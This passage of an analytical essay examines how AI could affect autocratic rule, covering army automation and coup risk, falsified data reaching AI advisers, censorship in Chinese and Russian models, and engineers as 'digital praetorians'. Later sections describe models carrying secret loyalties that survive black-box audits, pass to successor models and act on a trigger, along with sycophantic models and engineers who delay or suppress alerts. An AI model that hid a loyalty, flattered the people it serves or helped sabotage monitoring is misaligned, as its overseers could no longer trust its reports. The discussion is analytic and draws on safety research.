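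Police work has moved in a similar direction. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber describes how China has given AI more and more of the tasks that police officers once did, while the officers watch screens in command centres, much as drone pilots do. Lawfare reports that China also uses semi-autonomous police robots.

Remote control has political effects even though humans remain in charge. An operator in a command centre may find it easier to obey a cruel order because he doesn't see the crowd up close and nobody in it can appeal to him. The ruler also needs fewer people to use the same amount of force, so he can choose them more carefully, perhaps from the small communities of trust that Quinlivan described. But each of them controls more of that force, so a plotter who wins over one room of operators may gain a whole district's police force.

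### The danger of the transition

Even if machines could eventually protect the ruler from his army, he could still face a coup in the years before they were ready. Forethought observes that building a significant military force has always taken many people a long time, which has made it visible. It thinks that much more advanced AI could make the process quick and secret. Until then, officers are likely to notice what the ruler is building and realize that they should act before he finishes it.

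The invented payoffs from the earlier example of the vizier show when officers would support a coup. Loyalty is worth 4 to an officer while he keeps his post, a successful coup is worth 6 and a failed one is worth 0. Suppose a dismissed officer gets a pension worth 1, and r is the probability that machines will replace him. Loyalty is then worth 4 × (1 − r) + 1 × r, or 4 − 3r.

| State of the machine guard | Chance that a coup succeeds | Value of a coup | The officer rebels if r is above |
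|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet built | 50% | 3.0 | 33% |
| Partly built | 40% | 2.4 | 53% |
| Complete | 10% | 0.6 | He never rebels |

An officer who expected to keep his job would stay loyal at every stage. An officer who thinks he will probably lose his job has good reason to rebel early, because a coup becomes less promising with each machine the ruler buys. Once the machine guard is complete, he is better off taking the pension.

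The ruler could try to buy the officers off with a pension. If it were worth more than 3, none of them would gain by rebelling, even if they were certain to lose their posts. But they would have to believe that he would keep paying them after he no longer needed them. As Svolik argues, no court can make him keep such a promise. The promise is credible now because the army can remove him, and the machines are meant to take that ability away.

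Rulers tried to disband or bypass their armies long before AI. These five cases are well known, and they are not a representative sample.

| Ruler | What he did | Force on his side | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim III, Ottoman Empire | Built a modern army beside the Janissaries, the old infantry corps | The new army, which he agreed to disband when the revolt came | Rebels deposed him in 1807 |
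| Mahmud II, Ottoman Empire | Destroyed the Janissaries in 1826 | Loyal artillery | He reigned until he died in 1839 |
| José Figueres, Costa Rica | Abolished the army in 1948 | The irregulars who had just won him a civil war | His security minister tried to overthrow him in 1949 and failed |
| Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana | Expanded a separate presidential guard | The guard, which was weaker than the army | Army and police officers overthrew him in 1966 |
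| Jean-Bertrand Aristide, Haiti | Disbanded the army in 1995 | Foreign troops, who had restored him to power | Former soldiers joined the revolt that drove him out in 2004 |

Selim and Mahmud both faced the Janissaries but handled them differently. Selim built his new army openly for more than a decade, then gave it up when the revolt began. Mahmud spent years putting loyal men into senior posts and strengthening the artillery before he announced another modern force in 1826. The Janissaries mutinied, as he may have expected, and his gunners shelled their barracks.

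Mahmud, Figueres and Aristide all had a force that could beat the old army before they abolished it. An autocrat who wants to automate must likewise have machines that can defeat the army before its officers conclude that the machines will replace them. Nkrumah's guard was large enough to offend the regular officers, who listed it among their grievances, but too small to stop their coup. A small unit of guard robots outside the palace could also provoke the officers without being able to stop them.

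A threat to officers' jobs also raises the risk of a coup more if it falls on all of them. In Capozza's model, selective terror protects regimes, while indiscriminate terror topples them. Losing a job is much milder than terror, but the logic seems similar. If the ruler replaces only disloyal officers, the others can hope to keep their posts by behaving well. But if officers hear that machines will replace half the army within two years, each learns that good behaviour won't save him and that his colleagues have heard the same thing. The announcement could give a divided officer corps the common knowledge it needs to coordinate.

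A cautious ruler would therefore avoid announcing a target for his army like the UAE's two-year one. He might begin with border drones, which officers want because they save soldiers' lives, and have the palace keep control of the software. He might also wait until just after a failed coup. Sudduth's argument about purges implies that this is a good time, because the surviving officers are then frightened and suspicious of one another.

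Both plans require him to judge how much his officers suspect and how many units they could bring into a coup. The officers themselves and the intelligence chiefs who watch them are best placed to tell him, but they have strong reason to mislead him if he means to replace them too.

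## Would an AI adviser give a ruler better information than a frightened official?

Officers who fear for their posts mislead a ruler, and even loyal officials hold back bad news if they think he will blame them for it. An AI system has no job to lose and cannot go to prison, so a ruler might hope it would tell him when the harvest has failed or his war plan won't work. But much of its information comes from the same frightened people. Its developers may also have trained it to respect official doctrine, and it may have learned to flatter.

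### How errors build up

In Putkaradze's model, a dictator sets a target, such as a certain amount of grain a year, and adjusts his orders according to what his advisers report. At first they tell the truth, and in the simulations the gap between target and reality shrinks by about nine-tenths in the first year. But bad weather and other accidents keep pushing the country away from the target, and whenever it falls short the advisers hide a little more. They can't withdraw an old lie without making the figures look suddenly worse, so the errors accumulate. The dictator sees little wrong, so he does little to correct it. Putkaradze assumes that orders take effect in about two months and that reports decay over about 20 months. With those values, once the country is falling behind, the dictator sees at most about a tenth of the real shortfall.

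Consulting more advisers doesn't help if they are all afraid, because the average of their reports drifts in the same way. Putkaradze matches the model to Soviet grain figures for 1928–1940, but he chose some of its parameters to fit those figures, so the match is not an independent test. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that lies never shrink. An AI adviser might not fit that assumption, since it loses nothing by correcting last month's estimate, but it would still need a source for its figures.

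### The authoritarian data problem

*Juking the Stats*, a study of Chinese data, explains that rulers use economic statistics to check on lower officials because statistics are cheaper than audits. Officials therefore have the most reason to falsify the figures that the ruler watches most closely. An AI system that learns from those figures will repeat the false information, even though it has no motive to lie.

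The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could favour dictatorships by letting them gather all their information in one place and use it. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, replied that AI could weaken an autocracy by confirming its rulers' fantasies. Suppose an AI system rates a province as content because nobody there complains. The ruler sends no inspectors, so nobody records any complaints, and the next year's data make the province look even more content. In a democracy, a newspaper or an opposition party might expose the mistake.

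In a later blog post, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023), one of the three called their bold statements "plausibility claims" and said he thought the political scientist Eddie Yang had since produced much better evidence. Yang studied how well AI can censor when it learns from people who already censor themselves. He took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. Adding more posts from the same censored network barely improved the AI's accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where the Chinese state could not delete them, improved it significantly. In a conference paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during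 political crises, when a ruler most needs to know what people think.

Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, point out that free countries supply autocracies with useful information, and that censorship and propaganda affect AI built in democracies. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, is more doubtful about how much the foreign data help. People on Weibo use puns and coded phrases that are rare on Twitter, and he cites simulations in which outside data did not make up for the bias. Both accounts can be right if foreign data reduce the problem without solving it.

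Yang tested a censor, not an adviser. But an adviser asked how people would react to a rise in bread prices needs the same missing information, which is what people would say if they weren't afraid. Rulers have some private sources, such as secret opinion polls, petition systems and police who can read private messages. But people learn to be careful in private too. In September 2025 microphones picked up Xi and Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who joked about it to a colleague, who never received the message.

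Buying a foreign model doesn't avoid the problem either. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, as Yang (2024) notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, so any model learns Chinese largely from text written under censorship. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence through six studies, from state media in training data to the answers of commercial models. One study asked GPT-5.5, an American model, about politics in 38 countries, in English and in each country's main language. The less open a country's media, the more often the local-language answer favoured its rulers more than the English one did, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*. This comparison shows only a correlation, but the team also ran training experiments to test the cause. A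 ruler who consults an American model in his own language may therefore get some of his own propaganda back, and would do better to ask in English.

### Political censorship in AI models

Some models also withhold information because their developers have trained them to. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a service that could influence public opinion.

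For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the questions and DeepSeek about 36%, while no American model refused more than 3%. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that weaker ability or general caution does not fully explain the Chinese models' refusals. Pan and Xu warn that they cannot prove regulation caused the difference.

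A ruler should worry more about false answers than refusals, because he may not notice them, whereas a refusal is obvious. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request was about China. They were also reluctant to help organise people in support of the government, which suggests that the restriction is aimed at collective action more than at criticism.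 A broader test compared how much more often Chinese and American models refused political requests than other harmful ones. The two groups differed by 18.4 points, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.24), so the comparison of near-identical requests is stronger evidence. In Chinese, the models more often gave evasive answers instead of openly refusing, and a ruler might mistake these for reassurance.

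The pattern also appears in Russian models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when researchers asked in Russian about political figures. Some refusals may have reflected a real lack of information, because the reply was sometimes that the model had no information about the person.

These researchers tested models that citizens can use, but a ruler could order a version without the restrictions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) suggests that this is often possible. The Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered all 32 of the paper's sensitive questions accurately in English, so it had the information, but in Chinese it refused those on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Removing refusals wouldn't necessarily remove the slant. Another Chinese model, Qwen, gave 94% of its Chinese answers a propaganda framing. The ruler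 would also depend on engineers to build the uncensored version and show it to him. They might leave a few restrictions in place for fear that it would criticise him, or filter its answers for their own purposes.

### Sycophancy

An AI adviser can also mislead a ruler by agreeing with him. Developers commonly train language models by asking people to compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. This makes the model more helpful, but it also rewards whatever else people like, including being told they are right. Researchers call the resulting behavior sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

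Two studies from 2025 measured how readily AI models agree with their users. Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google questions about mathematics and medicine, and then disputed the answers. In about 15% of cases, the objection led the model to a wrong answer. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel with an AI system. Participants who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those answers higher and trusted the AI more.

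These participants were ordinary people, and companies have since replaced the models. But a ruler who judges an adviser by how satisfied he feels would probably make the same mistake. His own AI could flatter him more than a commercial one if his aides rated its answers during training. They would be afraid to approve an answer that called his war unwinnable, so the model would learn to avoid such answers.

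A ruler can detect flattery more easily in an AI than in a minister. He can present a plan to one copy of the AI as his own and to another copy as a rival's, then compare their assessments. He can't do this with a minister who already knows whose plan it is.

### Getting around the officials

Some facts leave traces that officials can't easily alter. Satellites can show how much land farmers have planted, market prices rise when food is short, and meters record how much electricity a factory uses. AI makes it cheaper to collect and compare such data for a whole country. *Juking the Stats* found that the gap between reported economic growth and growth in electricity use widened in Chinese provinces in years when their leaders changed. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their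 yearly growth by as much as 35%. On that estimate, a country that grew by 2% could report as much as 2.7%.

The ruler can also consult several models. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models' descriptions of 3,991 political figures and found that their judgements varied with the language and the developer's home region. If Chinese, Russian and American models agree about a foreign leader despite these differences, the ruler has some reason to believe them. But their agreement about his own country's harvest is worthless if they all take the figures from the same ministry, just as agreement among the frightened advisers in Putkaradze's model is worthless.

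A ruler can also ask an AI system questions he would not ask a rival. If he asks his security chief which general could replace him as ruler, the chief may start to consider backing that general. An AI system won't pass the question on if nobody else can read the conversation and the AI has no aims of its own.

### A worked example

Suppose each of ten provinces harvests 10 million tonnes of grain but reports 12 million. The country needs 90 million tonnes for food and seed, and the ruler exports the rest. An AI system that has only the reports will put the harvest at 120 million tonnes and recommend exporting 30 million. The actual harvest is 100 million tonnes, so this leaves 70 million at home, 20 million less than the country needs.

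The AI would also be far too confident. If it assumes that each report contains an independent random error of about 5%, the errors mostly cancel out across ten provinces, and it will give its total a margin of error of about 3%. But the true harvest is 17% below its estimate, because the provinces all exaggerate and those errors don't cancel out. Checking the AI's past forecasts against later reports wouldn't reveal the problem. If the provinces exaggerate by 20% every year, the AI can predict next year's reports almost perfectly and still overestimate the harvest by just as much.

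Now suppose a satellite survey of one province, conducted independently of its governor, finds 10 million tonnes instead of 12 million. Whether this corrects more than that province's figure depends on what the AI infers about the other nine provinces.

| What the AI uses | Estimated harvest | Recommended exports | Left at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 120 | 30 | 70 |
| One measured province; the other nine reports unchanged | 118 | 28 | 72 |
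| One measured province; the same correction to all ten | 100 | 10 | 90 |

*All figures are in millions of tonnes.*

The third row assumes that the other governors exaggerated as much as the first. That is reasonable if they all face the same targets and punishments, but if some were honest and others added 40%, one province would be a poor guide to the rest. The ruler would do better to survey several provinces at random without telling the governors which. Satellite estimates also have errors. If the margin of error were 5%, the corrected harvest would be between 95 and 105 million tonnes, so a cautious ruler would export only 5 million.

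A sycophantic AI could undo the correction. If the ruler has already announced a record harvest, it may treat the measured province as an exception and give him the second row.

An experienced agriculture minister might do better than an AI that has only the reports. He may have padded the figures himself as a governor, so he knows roughly how much to subtract and quietly keeps grain in reserve. A ruler who replaced him with an AI that took the reports at face value would lose that knowledge and export the reserve.

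### When would AI advice help?

AI is most likely to improve a ruler's judgement about harvests, factories, roads and prices, where he can measure something that his officials can't alter. It is least likely to help him predict what people will do once they stop being afraid, such as whether a garrison will fire on a crowd. Satellites can't measure this, and the people who know have good reason to hide it. An AI system might still give him a precise probability, and Lian and Anastasopoulos warn that an automated system can make bad data look authoritative. A ruler may doubt a spy chief's assurance that all is well but believe an AI system's equally mistaken estimate.

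Accurate information can prevent a bad decision only if it changes the ruler's mind. In Egorov and Sonin's later model, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, well-informed subordinates have no power to stop a disastrous decision. An AI adviser would have no more power than they do, so it would do little for a ruler who refuses to listen. It could do more for one who wants the truth but can't convince his officials that it is safe to tell him, because they remember that the last person who did was punished.

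## Could the engineers who run the AI become the new threat?

A ruler who gets his information from an AI system has to trust the people who run it. They connect the databases, repair faults, retrain the model and decide what he sees. Gunitsky and Schneier call these people digital praetorians, after the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguard, which murdered an emperor in AD 193 and then auctioned off the throne.

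A ruler can judge most of his officials at least roughly. He may never have run a province, but he knows what a riot looks like, and a governor's rivals will tell him what the governor did wrong. If he replaces many of these officials with AI, he comes to depend on a few engineers whose work, as Gunitsky points out, is too technical for him to evaluate. When he receives no warning about a general, the general may be loyal, the software may have failed, or somebody may have removed the warning, and the ruler can't tell which.

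### How engineers could mislead a ruler

Engineers control what data the system collects. If one of them dropped a garrison's phone records during an upgrade, the AI would report nothing suspicious at that garrison because it would have nothing to examine. To catch the omission, the ruler would have to notice one missing source among hundreds.

The engineers also decide which alarms to pass on. Lian treats the threshold for an alarm as the regime's choice, but in practice an engineer may set it. In the earlier example of a state with 20 plotters among its officials, an engineer who wanted to protect a plot could quietly switch from the medium threshold to the high one. The system would then miss ten plotters instead of two. But the share of alarms that were correct would rise from 8% to 33%, so the ruler might well see the change as an improvement.

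Delay is probably the easiest kind of sabotage to excuse, because real systems often break down. Presentation also matters, since the same intercepted call can appear as a red banner on the ruler's screen or as one line in a weekly table.

Gunitsky and Schneier note that engineers can also adjust the algorithms that determine whom the police arrest. A false alert about the loyal commander of the palace guard could help plotters more than hiding an alert about themselves, because the ruler would then remove his own protector.

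### Prigozhin's march, repeated

On 23 June 2023 Prigozhin announced on Telegram that he was moving against Russia's military leadership. His men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow. He called them back the next day, after a deal, when they were about 200 km from the capital.

Gunitsky and Schneier imagine a future ruler in Putin's position who gets his warnings from software that sorts intercepted communications, cameras that recognise faces, and dashboards built from regional reports. The engineers who run these systems make a deal with a challenger. Alerts then reach the ruler a few hours late, camera feeds degrade at inconvenient moments, and a recognition system stops working. The essay compares this to the fall of Nero, whose Praetorian Guard could abandon him for a rival and so did not need to kill him.

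Some of this filtering already happens. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that Russia's Investigative Committee uses AI to process terabytes of video and identify suspects, according to its head, Alexander Bastrykin. The investigators see what the software selects, although this is police work after the event and not a warning system for the president.

A delay of a few hours could matter a great deal. Rostov is about 1,100 km from Moscow by road, so a column averaging 70 km an hour would need about 16 hours. A six-hour delay would leave the ruler ten hours to block roads and find units willing to fight. The same delay would leave him no time against a plot inside the capital, where the soldiers might have only a few streets to cross.

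But the real march is a poor example of the engineers' power. Nobody could have hidden the mutiny, because its leader was announcing it to the world. *The Washington Post* reported a month later that the security services had warned Putin two or three days in advance and that he still failed to act in the first hours. If so, he did not lack information. Engineers would have most influence over a quieter plot, in the weeks when the only signs were a few odd meetings and phone calls.

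### What Russia offered its programmers

Gunitsky cites Russia as evidence that regimes already know how hard these people are to replace. When IT specialists started to leave after the invasion of February 2022, the Kremlin gave tech workers deferments from conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When Putin ordered mobilisation seven months later, they received full waivers. An AI system needs only a few engineers, but Gunitsky explains that a regime can't know in advance which ones and can't train replacements quickly, so it has to keep all the candidates.

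The concessions may have been only a response to a labour shortage. Shadayev, the digital minister, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country that year, roughly a tenth of the total. Any government would try to stop that, because banks and railways need programmers too. The benefits went to the whole industry, including game developers. The defence ministry also exempted some employees of banks, telecoms companies and the media from mobilisation, though the Kremlin presumably didn't see them as a threat to its power.

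A shortage gives workers bargaining power, but the Russian programmers had it because they could leave, not because they could betray anyone. They used it to get cheaper mortgages, which is very different from influencing who governs. A deferment also gives the state power over the person who receives it, since he may lose it if he leaves his job. Better evidence for digital praetorians would be a ruler who gave political favours to the few people running his security systems, or who caught one of them lying and didn't dare to dismiss him.

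### Secret loyalty

An engineer who delays alerts has to be at work on the day of the coup. He wouldn't have to be if the AI itself secretly served someone other than the ruler. Forethought likens such an AI to a human spy. Its paper *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts a loyalty as secret only if somebody caused it intentionally and did not disclose it, which excludes aims that a system acquires by accident.

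That agenda summarises a paper by Kwon and colleagues, who distinguish secret loyalties by how widely they apply and how much the model decides for itself. The simplest kind performs one fixed action in response to one fixed trigger, like a guard who opens a gate for anyone with the password. The most flexible kind assesses each situation and does whatever would help the person it secretly serves. Either kind could help overthrow a ruler, but the simplest can't adapt if the plan changes.

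Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to insert a secret loyalty into a model, but a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary could also do it. They might act while the company is developing the model, or tamper with its training data, which is the subject of Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). An autocracy that adapts a finished model for its ministries gives its own engineers another opportunity to insert one.

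The loyalty could outlast the person who put it there because every copy of the model carries it. Shooting the engineer wouldn't end the threat, as shooting a spy would, and the ruler might kill the only person who could tell him what to look for. Companies also use AI to help build its successors. Forethought describes a chain in which one secretly loyal generation makes the next one loyal too, until systems with the same hidden loyalty reach the army. Buying several systems wouldn't necessarily help, since they might all derive from one compromised model.

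A ruler who demands an AI loyal only to him may make it harder to detect one that secretly obeys someone else, such as an engineer. Unconditional obedience to any individual is a warning sign in a system that is supposed to put the law first. But an inspector expects to find such obedience in a system designed to obey one man above the law, and has to establish whom it obeys.

### Do audits find hidden loyalties?

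In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. AI systems could already learn to deceive users about their intentions, but only in basic ways that were easy to detect. Later research is less reassuring, though it covers models that researchers altered for the purpose, not known cases of sabotage.

Auditors' success depends heavily on how much they can see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

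*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and did not disclose it when asked directly. The researchers built an AI investigator that chose among auditing tools, and the most effective tools used other AI models to generate varied test questions. Success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, so a method that works on one hidden loyalty may miss another. These auditors also had an advantage that a ruler would lack, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour to find.

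*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models and that these go undetected in "black-box" audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers. A government that rents a model over the internet may be limited to black-box audits. It can inspect an open-weight model more closely if it has people who know how.

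The same paper mentions a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users noticed that the searches it displayed included searches for Musk's opinions. xAI attributed the behaviour to the model's reasoning about who had made it, and changed the model's instructions. The behaviour may therefore have been an accident rather than a secret loyalty, but it suggests how a system could favour one man's opinions without anyone announcing it.

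*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a secret loyalty can cause catastrophic harm only if three conditions hold at once, one of which is that the person behind it can actually train the AI to be loyal to him. These conditions are a good reason to worry less about an AI takeover of a whole country. But an autocrat also has to worry about much smaller acts of disloyalty, because suppressing a single alert at the right moment might be enough to end his rule.

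Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autocrat thinks there is a 10% chance that his AI system has a hidden loyalty. If an honest audit would find it 60% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.90), or about 4%. If the audit would find it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8%, so he learns very little. He would need an expert to tell him how likely the audit was to find a hidden loyalty. An undetected loyalty would raise h, the yearly chance that the AI brings him down, without changing his own estimate of it.

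### Praetorians without swords

The Roman comparison exaggerates what engineers can do alone. The Praetorian Guard had thousands of armed men in the capital, while engineers have no troops and no public following. An engineer who switched off every camera in the city would still need someone else to arrest the ruler.

Even the real Praetorian Guard depended on people with larger armies. It abandoned Nero in AD 68 for Galba, a provincial governor already in revolt. Didius Julianus, who bought the throne in 193, kept it for about nine weeks, until Septimius Severus marched on Rome with his legions and dismissed the Guard. The engineers who run the AI are weaker still, and are dangerous mainly as allies of military officers. Singh's work suggests that they could be valuable allies, because officers join the side they expect to win, and the engineers could influence what the officers and the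 ruler believe about other units.

An engineer also has less to gain from betraying the ruler than a general does. He is unlikely to become ruler himself, so his reward depends on a challenger's promise, which no court would enforce. A new ruler who owes his position to dishonest engineers has a strong reason to replace them. If he can't replace them either, they can still bargain with him after the coup, which makes the promise more credible.

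The old ruler can respond by watching his engineers or dividing them. He could have separate teams process the same intercepted calls, then compare their reports. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of siding with a plot, independently of the others, and that an honest team always reports what it finds.

| Teams | Chance that every team hides the plot | Chance that at least one team is disloyal |
|---|---|---|
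| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 19% |
| Three | 0.1% | 27% |

Dividing the work among rival teams makes it much harder to hide a plot but gives more people the chance to leak secrets or invent accusations. When two teams disagree, the ruler must decide which is lying about work he doesn't understand. The teams will also be tempted to withhold data and report each other's mistakes as treason. The ruler faces much the same problems when he counterbalances with rival armies and secret services, and AI was attractive partly as a way to avoid them.

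The table also depends on the teams being independent, which would be hard to arrange. Engineers on different teams may have studied together and still be friends. If every team runs the same model and that model has a secret loyalty, three honest teams could all give the ruler the same false reassurance. Forethought recommends that democratic governments buy critical systems from several independent providers, and this advice would also suit a frightened autocrat.

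An autocrat may not find enough engineers he trusts to form even one team. In Quinlivan's figures, Saddam Hussein's tribe made up about 0.1% of Iraq's population, or around 18,000 people in 1990. If one person in a thousand could maintain an advanced AI system, the whole tribe would include about 18 people who could do it.

### Who could check the engineers?

The ruler again faces the trade-off between loyalty and competence when he chooses someone to inspect the engineers' work. He has to trust an inspector who understands the systems, but the engineers can fool a loyal cousin who doesn't.

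The ruler can test some of the engineers' work without technical knowledge. He might order a trusted officer to behave like a conspirator for a week, then see whether an alert arrives and how long it takes. Regular tests would expose laziness and broken equipment and make routine dishonesty risky. They are much less useful against an engineer who does his job faithfully for years and intends to betray the ruler once. An AI system with a flexible secret loyalty presents the same problem, since it could behave well until the time came to betray him.

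Human informants give the ruler another check on the AI. They may occasionally learn of something it should have reported, which would reveal a gap in its coverage. But then he has to keep paying the informants he hoped to replace.

A regime with a large ruling party has more people and institutions that could check the engineers, including party inspectors, technical universities, rival agencies, and several leaders who would each lose if one faction captured the system. They don't all have to be loyal to the ruler, as long as each has a reason to expose the others. Zero Trust partly worked this way, because scientists and discipline officials built it together and local investigators confirmed its alerts.

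The ruler of a personalist regime has usually spent years weakening such bodies by putting relatives in charge of agencies, breaking up independent networks and punishing people who contradicted his favourites. An inspector who finds a fault in the palace's AI must therefore accuse somebody close to the ruler, and no institution will protect him if the ruler takes the other side, so he would be safer reporting that everything works.

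Carrozza and colleagues argue that AI's political effects depend heavily on the institutions a country already has, and the problem of keeping engineers in check seems a good example. But no study has yet compared how party and personalist regimes supervise the people who run their AI. A party's institutions can also fail. Local officials in China switched Zero Trust off when it threatened them. Inspectors may protect their own faction's engineers, and a party leader who concentrates power, as Xi has done, may gradually lose the independent checks that his predecessors had.

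A ruler can't easily rebuild those checks for the AI alone. Inspectors with access to the system's records and enough protection to tell him unwelcome truths could also learn which generals he suspects and what he asks about them, and use that knowledge against him. The bodies that could best protect a personalist ruler from his engineers are therefore likely to resemble those he dismantled because he feared his colleagues.

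### If the AI maintains itself

The threat from engineers may be temporary. Gunitsky believes that AI systems won't run themselves in the foreseeable future, but a prominent AI researcher he spoke to in the summer of 2026 was convinced that they would soon be fully autonomous. If that researcher is right, an AI system could find its own faults, retrain itself and build its successor, and the ruler could dismiss the engineers.

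He would also be dismissing the people most likely to notice tampering. Forethought warns that replacing human developers with AI could leave little human oversight of development and make it easy to alter systems undetected. Suppose each engineer has a 20% chance of discovering and reporting a colleague's sabotage, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is about 1% with 20 colleagues and 51% with three. The years before full automation could therefore be especially dangerous, because the last few engineers would control more of the state with fewer people watching them.

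One of the engineers could use that time to build a secret loyalty into the AI. The ruler would then dismiss him, believing the danger had gone. Each new version of the AI might inherit the loyalty, and by the time the ruler became suspicious, nobody in the country might remember how to inspect the system. He could ask another AI to inspect it, but he would need a reason to trust that one. A cautious ruler might therefore keep a few engineers employed long after he needed them to run anything, though he would still worry about what they were doing.

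## How much power would AI vendors and their home governments gain over the ruler?

Most autocrats would not employ the people who build their AI. Only a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can develop frontier models (the most capable at a given time). Gunitsky points out that most autocracies will have to rent such systems from abroad, so their digital praetorians will be foreigners. Even in China, private companies such as DeepSeek, rather than the party or state agencies, build the leading models.

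A vendor is a company that supplies the model, cloud service or computing power on which a government's AI runs. It could gain power over a ruler by cutting off his access, setting terms for how he may use the AI, changing the model through updates, or seeing what he asks the AI. The vendor's home government could order it to do some of these things, even if the company objected.

### Cutting off access

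On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that its other models stayed available.

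The government issued the order after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same flaws, but it complied. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A foreign ministry that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it for nearly three weeks because of a dispute between an American company and its own government.

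The June order's legal basis was new. It treated remote use of a model as an export, although Commerce had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not one, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners from every country, including friendly ones. A customer with employees in Canada sued. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power before. If the courts accept the department's reading, though, an official could cut off a foreign government's access with a letter.

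Because the older models kept working, customers had a worse service but still had one. The damage from a cut-off depends on what backup the ruler has kept. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, a ruler whose AI had a 2% yearly chance of bringing him down faced a 5.9% yearly risk of losing office. If a vendor switched off the AI and nobody did its work, every outside threat would succeed and his yearly risk would rise to 20%. If he had kept the loyal mediocrity on the payroll, the risk would rise only to 10.9%.

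A three-week outage at a random time would add less than one percentage point to his risk for the year. The increase could be larger if plotters heard about the outage in the news and chose to act during it.

### Terms of use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over contract terms that let the US military use its model, Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on the 26th. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a court opinion. The two sides had been negotiating a $200 million contract, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

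The government then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The district court ruled for Anthropic in August, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

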